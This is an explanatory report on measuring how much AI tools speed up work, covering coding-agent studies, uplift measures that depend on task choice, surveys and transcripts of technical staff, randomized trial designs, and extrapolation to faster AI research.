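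To keep the group fixed, Demirer and colleagues looked separately at developers who adopted a tool within three weeks of its release. Among early Claude Code users, the effect declined and levelled off during the summer and autumn of 2025. It then rose sharply when Anthropic released a better model, Opus 4.5, in late November. Early users of Copilot's autocomplete in 2022 had the same model throughout the period studied, and their gain did not grow after the initial jump.

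Demirer and colleagues conclude that better models mainly drove the later growth. The timing supports this, since gradual learning is unlikely to produce a sudden rise just as a new model comes out. The autocomplete result is less informative, because accepting or rejecting a suggested line takes little skill.

Practice could still have mattered. Developers with six months' experience of Claude Code may have been better prepared to use Opus 4.5 than those who started that week, and the analysis does not compare the two groups. A curve can also stay flat if people become more skilled while their initial enthusiasm fades. The results make a large, steady improvement with practice unlikely over these months, but the analysis could easily have missed a modest one.

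Demirer and colleagues found that coding agents roughly doubled commits, while the Cursor projects showed almost no lasting increase. The results differ partly because Demirer and colleagues average each person's percentage change, so a developer who goes from one commit a week to two counts as a 100% increase. The least active quarter of developers gained 217%, compared with 62% for the most active quarter. The Cursor study also measured whole projects, covered mostly older models, and compared adopters with projects where people may have been using other AI tools.

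### Reorganizing a firm and the productivity J-curve

A firm may need to change how it works before it gains much from AI, even if its employees already know how to use the tools. In *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson argue that major new technologies require investments that official statistics mostly miss, such as redesigned processes and retrained staff. As a result, the statistics understate productivity at first and later overstate its growth.

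A hypothetical firm produces 100 units a year. In the year it adopts AI, its staff spend 10% of their hours redesigning how they divide and check work, and they produce 90 units. The next year they return to full-time production and make 115 units with the new process.

| | Units produced | Growth in measured productivity | Growth if the redesign counts as output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | – | – |
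| Year of adoption | 90 | −10% | 0% |
| Following year | 115 | +28% | +15% |

The last column values the redesign at the 10 units the firm gave up for it. Measured productivity falls in the first year because the accounts include the hours spent on the redesign but not the new process those hours created. It then rises 28%, partly because production is recovering from an artificially low level. Even the 15% is partly a return on the redesign, which the accounts never recorded as an investment.

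An individual's learning curve can have the same shape for a different reason. The hypothetical worker in the first section was slower at first and then improved at the same kind of task. The firm's dip would occur even if every employee had years of practice with AI, because employees spend time changing the job itself. A trial that randomly allows AI on individual tasks can detect a worker's progress, but it usually leaves the firm's process unchanged, so it will miss most of the later gain from reorganizing.

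Both can happen at once, since hours spent learning a tool are also an investment missing from the accounts. But reorganizing a firm can take far longer than learning a tool. In testimony to the US Senate's banking committee, Rinehart (2026) cited the economic historian Paul David, who described the factory built around the electric dynamo as "a long-delayed and far from automatic business".

Firm-level evidence on coding agents doesn't yet show a clear J-curve, in which productivity dips before it rises. LeadDev reports that Suproteem Sarkar of the University of Chicago analysed tens of thousands of developers at 1,000 organizations. According to a summary by Plushcap, organizations merged 39% more pull requests after Cursor introduced its agent. However, the count of merged pull requests leaves out the hours a firm spends on reorganizing and the value of what it sells.

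Sarkar also found that developers with more work experience accepted more of the agent's code. *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?* reports that they were also slightly more likely to plan with the agent before asking it to write anything. These findings compare developers by work experience rather than practice with Cursor, so they can't show how quickly people learn to use the agent. They do suggest that knowing how to specify a task helps people delegate it.

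Demirer and colleagues' results suggest why a firm might have to reorganize. By weeks 21 to 30, coding agents had raised the number of lines changed by 741%, commits by 109% and pull requests by 65%, but finished software releases by only 20%. People still had to review, combine and test all that code. The researchers describe how much of a gain passes from one stage of the work to the next with the formula

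G = [θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

A is the factor by which output at the earlier stage grows, and G is the resulting growth factor at the next stage. θ measures how strongly the next stage depends on the earlier output rather than on human effort, and σ measures how easily that output and human effort can replace each other. The values that best fit the autocomplete results are θ = 0.75 and σ = 0.25, so ρ = −3.

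With these values, tripling the amount of code raises output at the next stage by about 53%. Even unlimited code would raise it by only 59%, because the human effort at that stage stays the same. Demirer and colleagues call the model highly stylized, and it assumes the same values at every stage. But it shows how a firm could give its programmers much better tools and gain little until it also changed how it reviews and releases software.

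The J-curve predicts that releases will eventually start to catch up as firms make those changes, but they may never catch up if careful human review remains necessary. The effect on releases did grow gradually over the 30 weeks, but that could be the normal delay between writing code and shipping it. Demirer and colleagues also found that developers had put more new apps on the major app stores since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not increased. Faster review inside a firm would not help increase use, because customers still have to find the software and want it.

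## When AI changes which tasks people choose to do

When AI makes a kind of work faster, people do more of it, and the extra work may be worth little. The extra apps that Demirer and colleagues counted may be an example. Someone who uses AI to build an app in an afternoon instead of three months may gain very little if they would never have built it without AI.

Any estimate of how much faster people work with AI depends on which tasks it covers. In May 2026, METR distinguished three measures. Uplift on old tasks is the time needed without AI to do the work people did before they had it, divided by the time needed with AI. Uplift on new tasks is the same ratio for the work people choose once they have AI, including anything they still do by hand. Uplift in value compares the value of what people produce with and without AI in the same number of hours, even if they change their tasks.

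### An engineer's working day

In METR's example, a software engineer divides an eight-hour day between documents and pull requests. AI halves the time a pull request takes but doesn't help with documents.

| | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Hours per document | 1 | 1 |
| Hours per pull request | 1 | 0.5 |
| Documents per day | 4 | 4 |
| Pull requests per day | 4 | 8 |

The old tasks, four documents and four pull requests, take eight hours without AI and six with it, an uplift of 33% (8/6). The new tasks, four documents and eight pull requests, would take 12 hours without AI and take eight with it, an uplift of 50% (12/8).

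The uplift in value depends on how well extra pull requests can make up for missing documents. METR illustrates it with the formula

value = √(documents × pull requests)

A day's work is then worth √(4 × 4) = 4 before AI and √(4 × 8) ≈ 5.66 with it, a rise of about 41%.

The 33% figure is too low because it leaves out the benefit of changing the mix. If the engineer kept writing equal numbers of documents and pull requests, AI would leave time for 5.33 of each, worth 33% more than before. Writing more pull requests than documents raises the gain to 41%. The 50% figure is too high because an engineer without AI would not choose to write twice as many pull requests as documents. They could produce the same value with 5.66 of each, which would take 11.3 hours instead of 12.

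The three measures differ more as AI saves more time on pull requests. In METR's more extreme case, a pull request takes five hours without AI and one hour with it. The engineer's daily output rises from four documents and 0.8 pull requests without AI to four of each with it. The last row of the table applies the same formula to an even larger saving.

| Time per pull request | Uplift on old tasks | Uplift in value | Uplift on new tasks |
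|---|---|---|---|
| From 1 hour to 30 minutes | 33% | 41% | 50% |
| From 5 hours to 1 hour | 67% | 124% | 200% |
| From 50 hours to 1 hour | 96% | 607% | 2,450% |

Uplift on old tasks can't exceed 100% here because the four documents still take four hours, but uplift on new tasks has no such limit.

### Why value normally lies in between

Cunningham and Whitfill (2026), in *Formal Uplift*, write the two time measures as

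uplift on old tasks = Σ t₀x₀ / Σ t₁x₀

uplift on new tasks = Σ t₀x₁ / Σ t₁x₁

Here t is the time one task of a given kind takes, and x is the number of tasks of that kind the person does. The subscript is 0 before AI and 1 with it, and the sums run over all kinds of task.

If the engineer can do the old work 1.33 times as fast with AI, they can do 1.33 times as much of it in a day. They would choose a different mix of tasks only if it was worth at least as much, so the value of a day's work must rise by at least 33%. Without AI, the new work would take a day and a half, so the engineer could have done two-thirds of it in a day. They chose the old work instead, so it must have been worth at least as much as that two-thirds. The new work is therefore worth at most 1.5 times the old.

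Economists face the same problem when they measure the cost of living, because shoppers buy more of whatever gets cheaper. The time a task takes corresponds to its price, and the working day corresponds to the person's income. A Laspeyres price index tracks the cost of the old basket of goods, while a Paasche index tracks the cost of the new one. The two uplifts in time are the inverses of these indices. A. A. Konüs showed in 1924 that, under certain conditions, the true change in the cost of living lies between the two indices.

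One condition is that doubling the amount of every task doubles the total value. If doubling all the work raised its value by only 41%, the engineer in the first example would produce 19% more value with AI, less than the 33% uplift on old tasks. Cunningham and Whitfill also define uplift in value as how much longer people would need to produce the same value without AI. The engineer's uplift would still be 41% by that definition, so anyone making a claim about value needs to specify which definition they are using.

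People must also choose the most valuable mix of tasks, which requires knowing how much AI helps with each one. METR's first trial is a good reason to doubt that they know this, because the developers who took part misjudged even the direction of AI's effect.

### How learning changes the mix of tasks

METR notes in a footnote that people, for example those still learning, may choose tasks for what they expect to gain later, and that this could reverse the usual order.

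Suppose the engineer wants to practise using AI for documents, although it doesn't save any time on them yet. They now write six documents and four pull requests a day. Those tasks take eight hours with AI and would take ten without it, so uplift on new tasks is 25%, compared with 33% on old tasks. Uplift in value is only 22%, the lowest of the three. The practice may save time later, but a study that ended that week wouldn't measure that benefit.

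A learning curve based on the tasks people currently do can also exaggerate how much more useful AI has become, because people learn to take on more of the work that suits it. An engineer new to the tool might keep their old mix of tasks at first, writing 5.33 documents and 5.33 pull requests a day. After some months, they might switch to four documents and eight pull requests. The measured time uplift on their current tasks would rise from 33% to 50%, even though AI still saves the same amount of time on each pull request as it did on the first day. The value of their work would rise less, from 33% to 41% above its level before AI.

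Randomized trials don't necessarily measure either of the two time uplifts. METR thinks developers in its trials probably submitted a mix of tasks somewhere between what they would have done before AI and what they did once they had it. The repeat trial also missed tasks that METR suspected had some of the largest time savings. Assigning a fixed task, as METR's November pilot did, prevents people from switching to other work, but the result leaves out any benefit of switching.

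### Work that is worth doing only when it is cheap

METR uses the term "Cadillac task" for work that people do only because AI has made it quick, and that adds much less value than the time saved suggests. The name comes from a comparison in *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory* (Cunningham, 2026). If a Cadillac suddenly costs the same as a Toyota, a Toyota driver may buy one and save a lot compared with the old price, but they gain only the difference in value between the two cars.

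One of the two researchers behind *Formal Uplift* began building personal apps with Claude Code once Anthropic's Opus 4.5 model could produce a working app from a single request. Each would previously have taken months. Cunningham and Whitfill argue that this doesn't show that his productivity massively increased. He had built almost no apps before, even when earlier tools made it somewhat quicker, which suggests that he didn't value them very highly.

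This reasoning limits how much a new task can be worth. If a person wouldn't spend ten hours on an app but will spend one, the app is worth more to them than one hour of other work but less than ten. Uplift on new tasks counts the app at the full time it would have taken without AI, which might be 200 hours.

Cunningham and Whitfill suspect that such tasks are common, and suggest they may partly explain why people report being two to ten times as productive while economic growth remains modest. That is plausible, but exaggerated reports and slow stages of work, such as code review, could also explain the gap.

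The estimated benefit also depends on whether researchers use the share of time people spent on each task before they had AI or after. Cunningham considers a tool that makes someone five times as fast at tasks that take up 10% of their time. In the table, the elasticity of substitution measures how readily people switch toward the faster tasks.

| Response to the faster work | Gain in output if 10% is the share before AI | Gain in output if 10% is the share after AI |
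|---|---|---|
| People need all tasks in fixed proportions (elasticity 0) | 8.7% | 40% |
| People keep the same division of time (elasticity 1) | 17.5% | 17.5% |
| People switch readily (elasticity 2) | 40% | 8.7% |

The two columns reverse because people who spend 10% of their time on this work after AI can have spent very different shares on it before. People who switch readily between tasks would have spent about 2% of their time on it, so making it faster adds little to what they already did. People who need all tasks in fixed proportions would have spent about 36%, and the tool frees most of those hours.

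Cunningham guesses that AI mostly helps with work that people would otherwise skip, such as literature reviews and extra fact-checking. If so, the last row is the most relevant, and someone who took the 10% from current usage records and assumed that AI hadn't changed how people divide their time would estimate about twice the true gain.

METR raises a similar objection to Tamkin and McCrory's 2025 estimate that Anthropic's Claude chatbot increases productivity by about 17%. Their estimate starts with a list of ordinary work tasks. People regularly use Claude for about 11% of these tasks, weighted by wages. Tamkin and McCrory then assume that Claude cuts the time for that work by 80%, the average saving they estimated from real conversations.

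METR thinks the result is more likely an overestimate than a lower bound. Uplift on old tasks is a lower bound, and the list also describes work from before AI, but each task on the list covers many smaller jobs, and people bring Claude the ones it does well. A translator may save 80% of the time on the paragraphs they give to Claude and much less on the rest of the text. Some of the paragraphs they give to Claude may also be ones nobody would otherwise have translated.

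### What 349 technical workers reported

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers about the speed and value of their work. The group included 129 academics and PhD students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 48 founders and managers. The median respondent reported a time uplift of 3x, meaning their tasks would have taken three times as long without AI. The median reported uplift in value was lower, ranging from 1.4x to 2x across three differently worded questions.

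One value question asked how many months people would have needed, without AI, to produce work as valuable as last month's. Another asked how many copies of themselves, all without AI, their team would need to replace them. A third asked what fraction of the value they would have produced without AI. This fraction should be roughly the inverse of the number of months. If the same value would have taken two months, one month without AI should produce about half of it. The answers didn't match closely, so differences in wording probably explain some of the range from 1.4x to 2x.

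The higher figure for speed is what METR expected if people had taken on quick but less valuable work, though METR was surprised that the gap wasn't larger. Suppose an academic spends four hours of a 40-hour week using AI to make a website that would otherwise have taken 30 times as long. Even if AI makes no difference to the other 36 hours, the week's work would have taken 156 hours without it, a time uplift of 3.9x. But the website might add almost nothing to the value of the academic's research.

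Respondents also estimated that AI had raised the value of their work by 1.3x in March 2025 and 2x in March 2026, and predicted 2.5x for March 2027. They gave the 2025 figure from memory, and these estimates may be too high. In METR's first trial, from around March 2025, developers believed AI had cut their time by 20%, an uplift of 1.25x, but the measured uplift was 0.84x. If people in 2026 overestimated by the same factor, a reported 2x would really be about 1.3x. This is only a rough adjustment, because the size of the error could easily have changed and the developers were judging time rather than value.

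METR looked closely at seven people who gave at least two value estimates of 10x or more. Two had public work that METR could inspect, and METR was confident both had overstated the gain. It was somewhat suspicious of two others and had too little information on another two. The last person seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, though METR suspected that the speed or quantity of work had risen more than its value.

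### Higher reports from experienced users

On average, respondents had programmed for 12 years, used AI for programming for 19 months, and used coding agents for seven months. People with more AI experience reported larger gains in value, as did those who used AI more or worked with Claude Code or Codex.

This could be a learning curve, but as with long-term chatbot users, it could also be that people who got little from AI stopped using it. Experienced users may also have shifted further toward tasks that AI makes quick. If they answered the value questions with speed in mind, which METR says is common, that shift would inflate their answers.

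Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, though the rate was much higher among METR's staff and their contacts. METR paid about 70% of participants, an average of $200 each, but people who had thought a lot about AI or held unusual views on it may still have been more likely to finish.

Such a low response rate could create the whole pattern. In a hypothetical population, half the workers have an uplift of 1.2 and half have an uplift of 2, regardless of experience. Newcomers have a 2% chance of responding whatever their uplift. Among experienced users, 3% of those with the larger uplift respond and 1% of those with the smaller one. Experienced respondents would then report an average uplift of 1.8 and newcomers 1.6, even though the true average is 1.6 in both groups. Paying for more responses wouldn't fix this if the same kinds of people kept responding.

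METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group. METR weakly favors the explanation that they lowered their answers because they knew about its earlier findings on exaggerated self-reports. They may have lowered them too far. Alternatively, their answers may be accurate because their work differs from other people's or gives them less chance to switch to tasks where AI helps most. The gap between their answers and other respondents' therefore can't show how much everyone else exaggerated.

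### Transcripts from seven METR staff

In a separate study, METR estimated time savings from 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven of its technical staff produced in January 2026. An AI model read a compressed version of each transcript and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce the successful results without AI. METR divided this estimate by the time staff spent working with Claude Code, which it estimated by adding up the ten-minute periods in which they typed at least one message.

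The time uplift on these tasks ranged from about 1.5x to 13x, depending on the person. METR calls this a "soft upper bound" on how much AI raised their productivity.

Task choice is one reason the true gain is probably lower. METR asked about eight pull requests by one staff member, who would not have done 3.5 of them without AI. Those 3.5 accounted for about 47% of the estimated time all eight would have taken without AI. If a person's measured uplift were 4x and 47% of the work had no value, the uplift from the rest would be about 2.1x. The extra work presumably had some value, so the true uplift would be between 2.1x and 4x. Eight pull requests from one person are too few to apply the 47% to everyone, but in a survey of Anthropic's staff that METR cites, 27% of the work done with Claude would not otherwise have happened.

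Transcripts also leave out work done without AI. METR gives the example of a researcher who spends four hours coding with a 4x uplift and four hours in meetings that AI doesn't affect. The day's work would have taken 16 + 4 = 20 hours without AI, an uplift of 2.5x. This is the uplift on new tasks, meaning those the researcher does with AI available. If the researcher also spent half the day coding before AI, those old tasks would now take five hours instead of eight, an uplift of 1.6x. With the value formula from the first example, the uplift in value would be 2x.

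The estimates of time without AI were probably too high as well. METR compared the model's estimates with 34 human ones. They typically differed by a factor of up to two or three, and the model's were usually higher. The model also processed each transcript separately, so its estimates could include work that a later session undid. When several staff estimated their own time savings for a few days, all their answers were below the study's central estimates.

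The person with the highest uplift, 11.6x, ran an average of 2.3 main agents at once. The other six averaged between 1.1 and 1.5 and had uplifts of 2.1x to 6.3x. The top user wrote detailed plans and instructions for checking the work, which sometimes let agents run alone for one to three hours. Managing agents this way could be a skill that comes with tool familiarity, and METR's trial in early 2025 would not have measured its benefit because developers worked on one task at a time. But someone who keeps several agents busy may also run out of important work and give them less valuable tasks. The transcripts can't show how much of the 11.6x comes from such tasks and how much from better use of the tool.

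The bound is "soft" because these staff may also have used AI for work outside Claude Code. If AI helped them more with that work, their total uplift could exceed the measured uplift, though METR thinks this is unlikely for the people in the study.

### Long days in OpenAI's Codex repository

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, applied a similar method to the public code of OpenAI's coding agent Codex. For 41 core contributors, it had three AI models estimate how long each merged pull request would have taken one experienced engineer without AI. It spread the median estimate over the days on which the contributor had recorded changes, then counted the days with more than 24 hours of estimated work.

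| Quarter | Days of work by contributors | At least 12 hours of unaided work | At least 24 hours of unaided work |
|---|---|---|---|
| April–June 2025 (partial) | 101 | 14.9% | 2.0% |
| July–September 2025 | 422 | 7.1% | 0.7% |
| October–December 2025 | 578 | 7.3% | 1.0% |
| January–March 2026 | 913 | 18.0% | 5.1% |
| April–June 2026 (partial) | 844 | 25.1% | 8.2% |

The rise from 2% to 8% was not steady. The share fell before rising sharply in 2026, and the 2% figure represents only two days out of 101. The increase since late 2025 is much better supported because it is based on hundreds of days in each quarter.

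The exact percentages are less reliable than the trend. The three models' estimates ranked pull requests by size in largely the same order, but for a typical pull request the highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest. If the median estimates were double the true time, a day counted as 24 hours of work would really contain 12, which a person could do in a long day without AI. Epoch also had no direct record of when people worked, so it could have assigned several days of work to the day a contributor recorded the changes.

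Even perfect estimates would give only an upper bound on the time saved because, as Epoch points out, the engineers would have built less or built things differently without AI. If a contributor spends eight hours on work that would take 24 by hand, the time uplift on that work is 3x. But without AI, the contributor might have met the same need by writing a simpler version in 12 hours, in which case AI saved four hours, not 16.

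## Study designs that separate learning from the effect of the tool

If everyone in a study starts using AI at the same time, they gain practice while the models improve, and researchers can't tell which of the two made them faster. A company might give all its programmers a coding agent in January and find that they work much faster by July. By then they have six months of practice and a newer model. More data from the same programmers won't help, because in July none of them is new to the tool and none still uses January's model.

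To separate the two causes, researchers also need to observe new users with the new model and practised users with the old one. The table gives invented average times, in minutes, for a task that takes 100 minutes without AI.

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| New users | 110 | 95 |
| Practised users | 100 | 70 |

Practice saves 10 minutes with the old model and 25 with the new one. The new model saves new users 15 minutes and practised users 30. The interaction is the extra 15 minutes that people save by having both practice and the new model, beyond the sum of what each saves alone. It equals the difference between the two savings from practice (25 − 10) or between the two savings from the model (30 − 15).

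The company sees only the fall from 110 minutes to 70. Of those 40 minutes, practice alone would have saved 10 and the new model alone 15, while the other 15 required both. The share due to learning is therefore 10 minutes or 25, depending on whether it includes the 15 that required both. A manager deciding whether to train new users of the new model needs to know that practice with it saves 25 minutes, while one deciding whether to buy it for practised staff needs to know that it saves them 30.

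These differences measure causal effects only if researchers randomly assign both the practice and the model. The old model must also stay available and unchanged. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) quotes a researcher who found that a model had begun refusing more requests after an update, and who could no longer get the earlier version. An update that reaches everyone at once doesn't bias the comparison between groups, but the result then describes a model that changed during the study.

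### Practice periods and randomized training

A trial can give every participant several weeks of practice with the tool before timing them. It then measures how much AI helps practised users, but not how much of that help comes from practice, because there is no unpractised group for comparison. Paid practice is also expensive, since 100 hours for each of 57 developers would cost $285,000 at the $50 an hour METR paid in its repeat trial. People who dislike the tool may drop out during the practice period, leaving those it suits.

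A tutorial takes much less time but teaches less. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), participants with access to AI first received a brief tutorial with a simple exercise unrelated to the main task, and 77% completed it. The group without AI had no such tutorial, so the result combines the effects of the assistant and the instruction. That is useful to an employer who plans to introduce both together, but it doesn't isolate the instruction's contribution.

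Researchers can measure the effect of training by giving everyone AI and randomly choosing who gets trained. The consulting trial did this, and a short overview of prompting slightly improved quality on suitable tasks. A longer programme would show more about the learning curve. But the untrained group also learns by using the tool, so the trial measures only the benefit of extra practice, not all practice.

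### Staggered start dates

Researchers can also randomize when people get access. If half of a company's programmers start in January and half in April, then in July they all use the same model, but the first half has had twice as long to practise. Companies may accept this more readily than a permanent control group, since they often introduce tools in stages anyway. One practitioner whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed considered such rollouts an underused opportunity for research.

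When groups start using a tool at different times, their start dates must not depend on who wants the tool or would benefit most. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) studied 718 firms that adopted coding assistants and agents at different times. The firms chose their own dates, so the researchers had to use difference-in-differences and assume parallel trends.

People who have not yet started using a tool also help researchers detect changes that would have happened anyway. *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?* (Awan, 2026) followed 669 developers before and after AI agents arrived in their repositories. Their code reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive, but so did those of 228 developers in repositories without agents. In a simple before-and-after comparison, this wider change in how developers review code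 would have looked like an effect of the agents.

Staggered starts are difficult mainly because people who are supposed to wait can often get AI elsewhere. Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) describes a trial that gave two months of Claude Code to 400 randomly chosen social scientists who had not yet adopted coding agents. Among those given access, 34% used AI for data cleaning and 42% for data analysis, compared with 25% and 35% of the control group. With such small gaps in use, a trial needs a very large sample to measure the effect of practice, as the Copilot trials showed.

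### Why hours of use are not a randomized treatment

If a study records how long each person has used AI, the analysis can include the number of hours:

log T = α + β₁A + β₂ log(1 + H) + β₃(A × log(1 + H))

T is the time a task takes, A is 1 when AI is allowed, and H is the person's hours of AI use before the task. Adding 1 to H keeps the logarithm defined for people with no earlier use. β₂ describes how the time without AI varies with H, and β₃ describes how the effect of allowing AI varies with H. If β₃ is −0.05, the ratio of time with AI allowed to time with AI disallowed is 23% lower for someone with 200 hours of use than for someone with none. At 400 hours, the ratio is only about 3% lower than at 200.

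When people choose their own hours of AI use instead of being randomly assigned them, the formula can't separate learning from differences between people. Suppose AI cuts the time by 30% for people whose work suits it, who have used it for 200 hours, and by only 5% for everyone else, who have used it for 20. Even if nobody has improved with practice, the formula would still give a 9% cut in the time with AI for each doubling of hours, almost the same as the 10% learning rate of the invented worker in the first section.

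Anthropic found that social scientists who had adopted coding agents on their own produced more research than those who hadn't. But six months after its trial began, those randomly given access had started 14% more empirical projects than the control group and had not submitted or posted more papers. Productive researchers may be more likely to adopt agents. The voluntary adopters may also have had more practice, and six months is a short time to finish a paper.

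Researchers can partly solve the problem by randomly offering early access and using the offer as an instrumental variable for hours of practice. The estimate then uses only the differences in practice that the offer created. The analysis also needs a term for the model version, and the users of each version must differ in how much they have practiced.

### Randomizing tasks or people

METR randomly assigned each task to be done with or without AI, so each developer worked under both conditions. This removes differences between people from the comparison and makes the estimate much more precise.

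Suppose 60 people each do ten tasks. On the logarithmic scale, people's average times have a standard deviation of 0.5, and the times of one person's tasks have a standard deviation of 0.6. If AI has the same effect on everyone, the standard errors are

randomizing tasks: 2 × 0.6 / √600 ≈ 0.05

randomizing people: 2 × √((0.5² + 0.6²/10) / 60) ≈ 0.14

The first design has an 80% chance of detecting a 13% speedup, but the second has that chance only if the speedup is at least 32%. Randomizing people would take about 480 participants to match the first design's precision. Giving each person more tasks would barely help, because most of the uncertainty comes from differences between people. Timing everyone before the trial would help more, because the analysis could then adjust for how fast each person already was.

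Randomizing people is still the better way to study practice, because a person can't be both a beginner and a practised user in the same week. Researchers can also combine the two methods by randomly choosing who practises for three months, then randomly allowing or forbidding AI on each person's tasks. This lets them measure AI's effect within each person and compare it between the two groups.

Even this design needs a large sample. With the same 60 people and a standard deviation of 0.2 in individual effects, the trial would reliably detect the effect of practice only if practice lowered the ratio of AI-allowed to AI-disallowed time by about 27%. At the invented worker's learning rate, a drop of that size takes three doublings of practice. METR's first trial, which did not randomize practice and had only 16 developers, could easily have missed a drop that large.

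*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends planning for an effect of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations and requiring a p-value below 0.005 for new claims about AI. To detect an effect of 0.4 standard deviations, a trial that measures each person once would need about 330 people. Detecting an interaction of the same size would take four times as many people, and detecting an interaction half as large would take 16 times as many, or about 5,300. Few teams could recruit that many professional programmers, so it makes more sense to create a large difference in how much participants have practiced than to compare people whose practice differs only slightly.

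### Carryover between conditions

When the same person works in both conditions, what they do in one can affect their results in the other. Suppose a task takes 100 minutes without AI and 80 with it, but only 90 without AI if the developer has just used AI to explore the same code. If every AI-disallowed task follows an AI-allowed one in this way, the trial will measure an 11% speedup when the true figure is 20%.

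Researchers can reduce carryover between tasks by drawing them from separate parts of the code. They can also randomize the task order and check whether AI-disallowed tasks go faster after AI-allowed ones. Knowledge can pass between colleagues, so it may be better to randomize whole teams when their members work closely together.

A lasting change in skill is harder to deal with, because a few days without AI won't undo it. *Cyborg evals* (2026) argues that almost all software engineers now depend on AI and have become much slower without it. The essay gives the example of a task that took eight hours in 2024 and takes 20 now, but offers no measurements.

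To measure such a decline, researchers can time people without AI on tasks from a common pool, randomly assign half of them to practise with AI for months while the other half waits, and then test everyone on new tasks from the same pool. For example, if the waiting group takes 100 minutes without AI and 95 with it, and the practised group takes 110 and 70, AI reduces the waiting group's time by 5% and the practised group's by 36%. But the practised group with AI takes only 30% less time than the waiting group without it. Because random assignment makes the tasks equally hard on average for both groups, the analysis doesn't need developers' forecasts.

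### When people refuse to work without AI

None of these designs can measure the effect on people who won't take part. METR considered randomizing developers instead of tasks and concluded that developers would be less tempted to hold back particular tasks, but that even more of them would decline to take part. Someone who dislikes doing half their work without AI will probably dislike doing all of it without AI even more.

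METR also lists short, intense trials with higher pay as an option. A developer might give up AI for two days at $150 an hour but not for three months at $50, though two days are too short to show much learning. Randomly allowing AI on 80% of tasks instead of half would also make it easier to take part, because developers would do only a fifth of their work without it. The trial would then need about 56% more tasks for the same precision.

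With fixed tasks, participants can't keep the work that AI helps with most out of the study. However, the researchers decide which work to measure, and participants are less familiar with the tasks than with their own projects.

Researchers could keep the work realistic by sampling tasks before anyone agrees to take part. For example, they could randomly pick 20 open issues from a project's public list and ask a developer to accept all of them. If the developer accepts 15, the researchers know which five are missing. Suppose AI saves 10% of the time on the accepted tasks, all 20 tasks take equally long, and the saving on the missing five could be from zero to 80%. The overall saving must then be between 7.5% and 27.5%. METR couldn't calculate such a range for its repeat trial because it didn't know how much work developers had withheld. The method would still miss work that never reaches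 the list, such as small fixes that people hand to an agent as soon as they notice them.

Comparing one model with the next avoids the problem of refusal, because everyone gets AI. *Cyborg evals* recommends this approach, and METR used it in its November pilot. Merali (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, had already randomly assigned 300 professional translators to one of 13 models or to no AI. Each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model raised translation speed by 12.3%. A 2025 experiment with the same main title similarly assigned more than 500 managers, data analysts and consultants.

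When researchers compare studies from different years, the people using better models have also had more years of practice. These experiments avoid that problem by testing different models within the same experiment. But they randomized only the model, so they compare the columns of the two-by-two table and not its rows. People may also need time to adjust to a new model, so a comparison in its first week could understate the improvement.

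### What reviews show about design and experience

Published results vary a lot between studies, but it isn't clear how much of the variation comes from study design. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* estimates that true effects average 0.33, with a standard deviation of about 0.47. If the effects are normally distributed, about one setting in four has a negative effect.

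The meta-analysis found no clear difference in effect between randomized and other studies (p = 0.20), or between studies that compared the same people with and without AI and studies that compared different people or repositories (p = 0.51). With only 14 productivity studies, ten of them randomized, it could have missed large differences. Studies with a lower risk of bias had an average effect of 0.08, compared with 0.50 for the rest. This gap could be due to chance (p = 0.09), but it raises the concern that weaker studies may exaggerate the benefit.

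The meta-analysis compared studies by six characteristics, none of which was practice with AI. It did separate students from experienced developers, but an experienced developer may be new to AI. More studies wouldn't reveal a learning curve unless they reported how much practice participants had.

Few studies separate learning from the effect of the tool. Of the 27 studies of developer productivity that Wittig and colleagues reviewed, 15 discussed any variable that might have affected their results. Six discussed experience as a developer, and only four discussed experience with AI tools. The true figure for AI experience may be somewhat higher, because the review counted only variables that a study linked to its productivity results. Seventeen of the 27 were one-off studies, which can't follow anyone's progress.

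Wittig and colleagues classified 71% of results based on people's perceptions as positive, compared with 55% of those based on objective measures. They also classified 54% of results with a statistical test as positive, compared with 81% of those described only as a tendency. Part of the second gap must come from small samples, since a real benefit counts as neutral if the study is too small to detect it.

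### What a trial report should state

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends recording people's earlier use of AI before random assignment and reporting every exclusion with its reason. For a trial that measures speed, the report should state:

- how many hours each participant had used the tested tool and similar ones, and whether the figures come from logs or memory
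- what training each group received, when it took place and how many people completed it
- which model versions people used, when these changed, and how much practice people gained during the trial
- how long tasks took with and without AI at each level of practice, so that readers can tell faster work with AI from slower work without it
- how many people declined to take part because they would have to work without AI
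- who chose the tasks, and how many they withheld, rejected or left unfinished, with the reasons and the numbers for each condition

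## From measured speedups to forecasts of automated AI research

Even a trial report with all these details would describe only how long tasks take with and without AI. Forecasters of automated AI research want to know how much faster AI systems improve because AI helps build them. To estimate this from a coding speedup, they have to make assumptions about the rest of a researcher's job and about computing power, which productivity trials don't test.

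### From a coding task to faster AI progress

Researchers also plan experiments, interpret results and talk to colleagues, so faster coding raises their total output by less than it raises their output of code. Researcher uplift is the factor by which AI raises the effective output of a researcher's own labour across all tasks. AI progress speeds up by less than researcher uplift because it also depends on computing power for experiments and training, which doesn't grow when researchers work faster.

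A simple version of the calculation is

researcher uplift = (growth in code output)^β

speed of AI progress = (researcher uplift)^0.55

β is the share of working time that researchers spent on coding before they had AI. The 0.55 is a rough estimate by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who gives computing power the remaining 0.45.

METR's returning developers took 18% less time on tasks in late 2025, which is about 22% more output per hour. If researchers at an AI company got the same speedup on coding and spent half their time coding, researcher uplift would be 1.10 and AI progress would be about 6% faster. Halving the time all their coding takes would make progress only about 21% faster.

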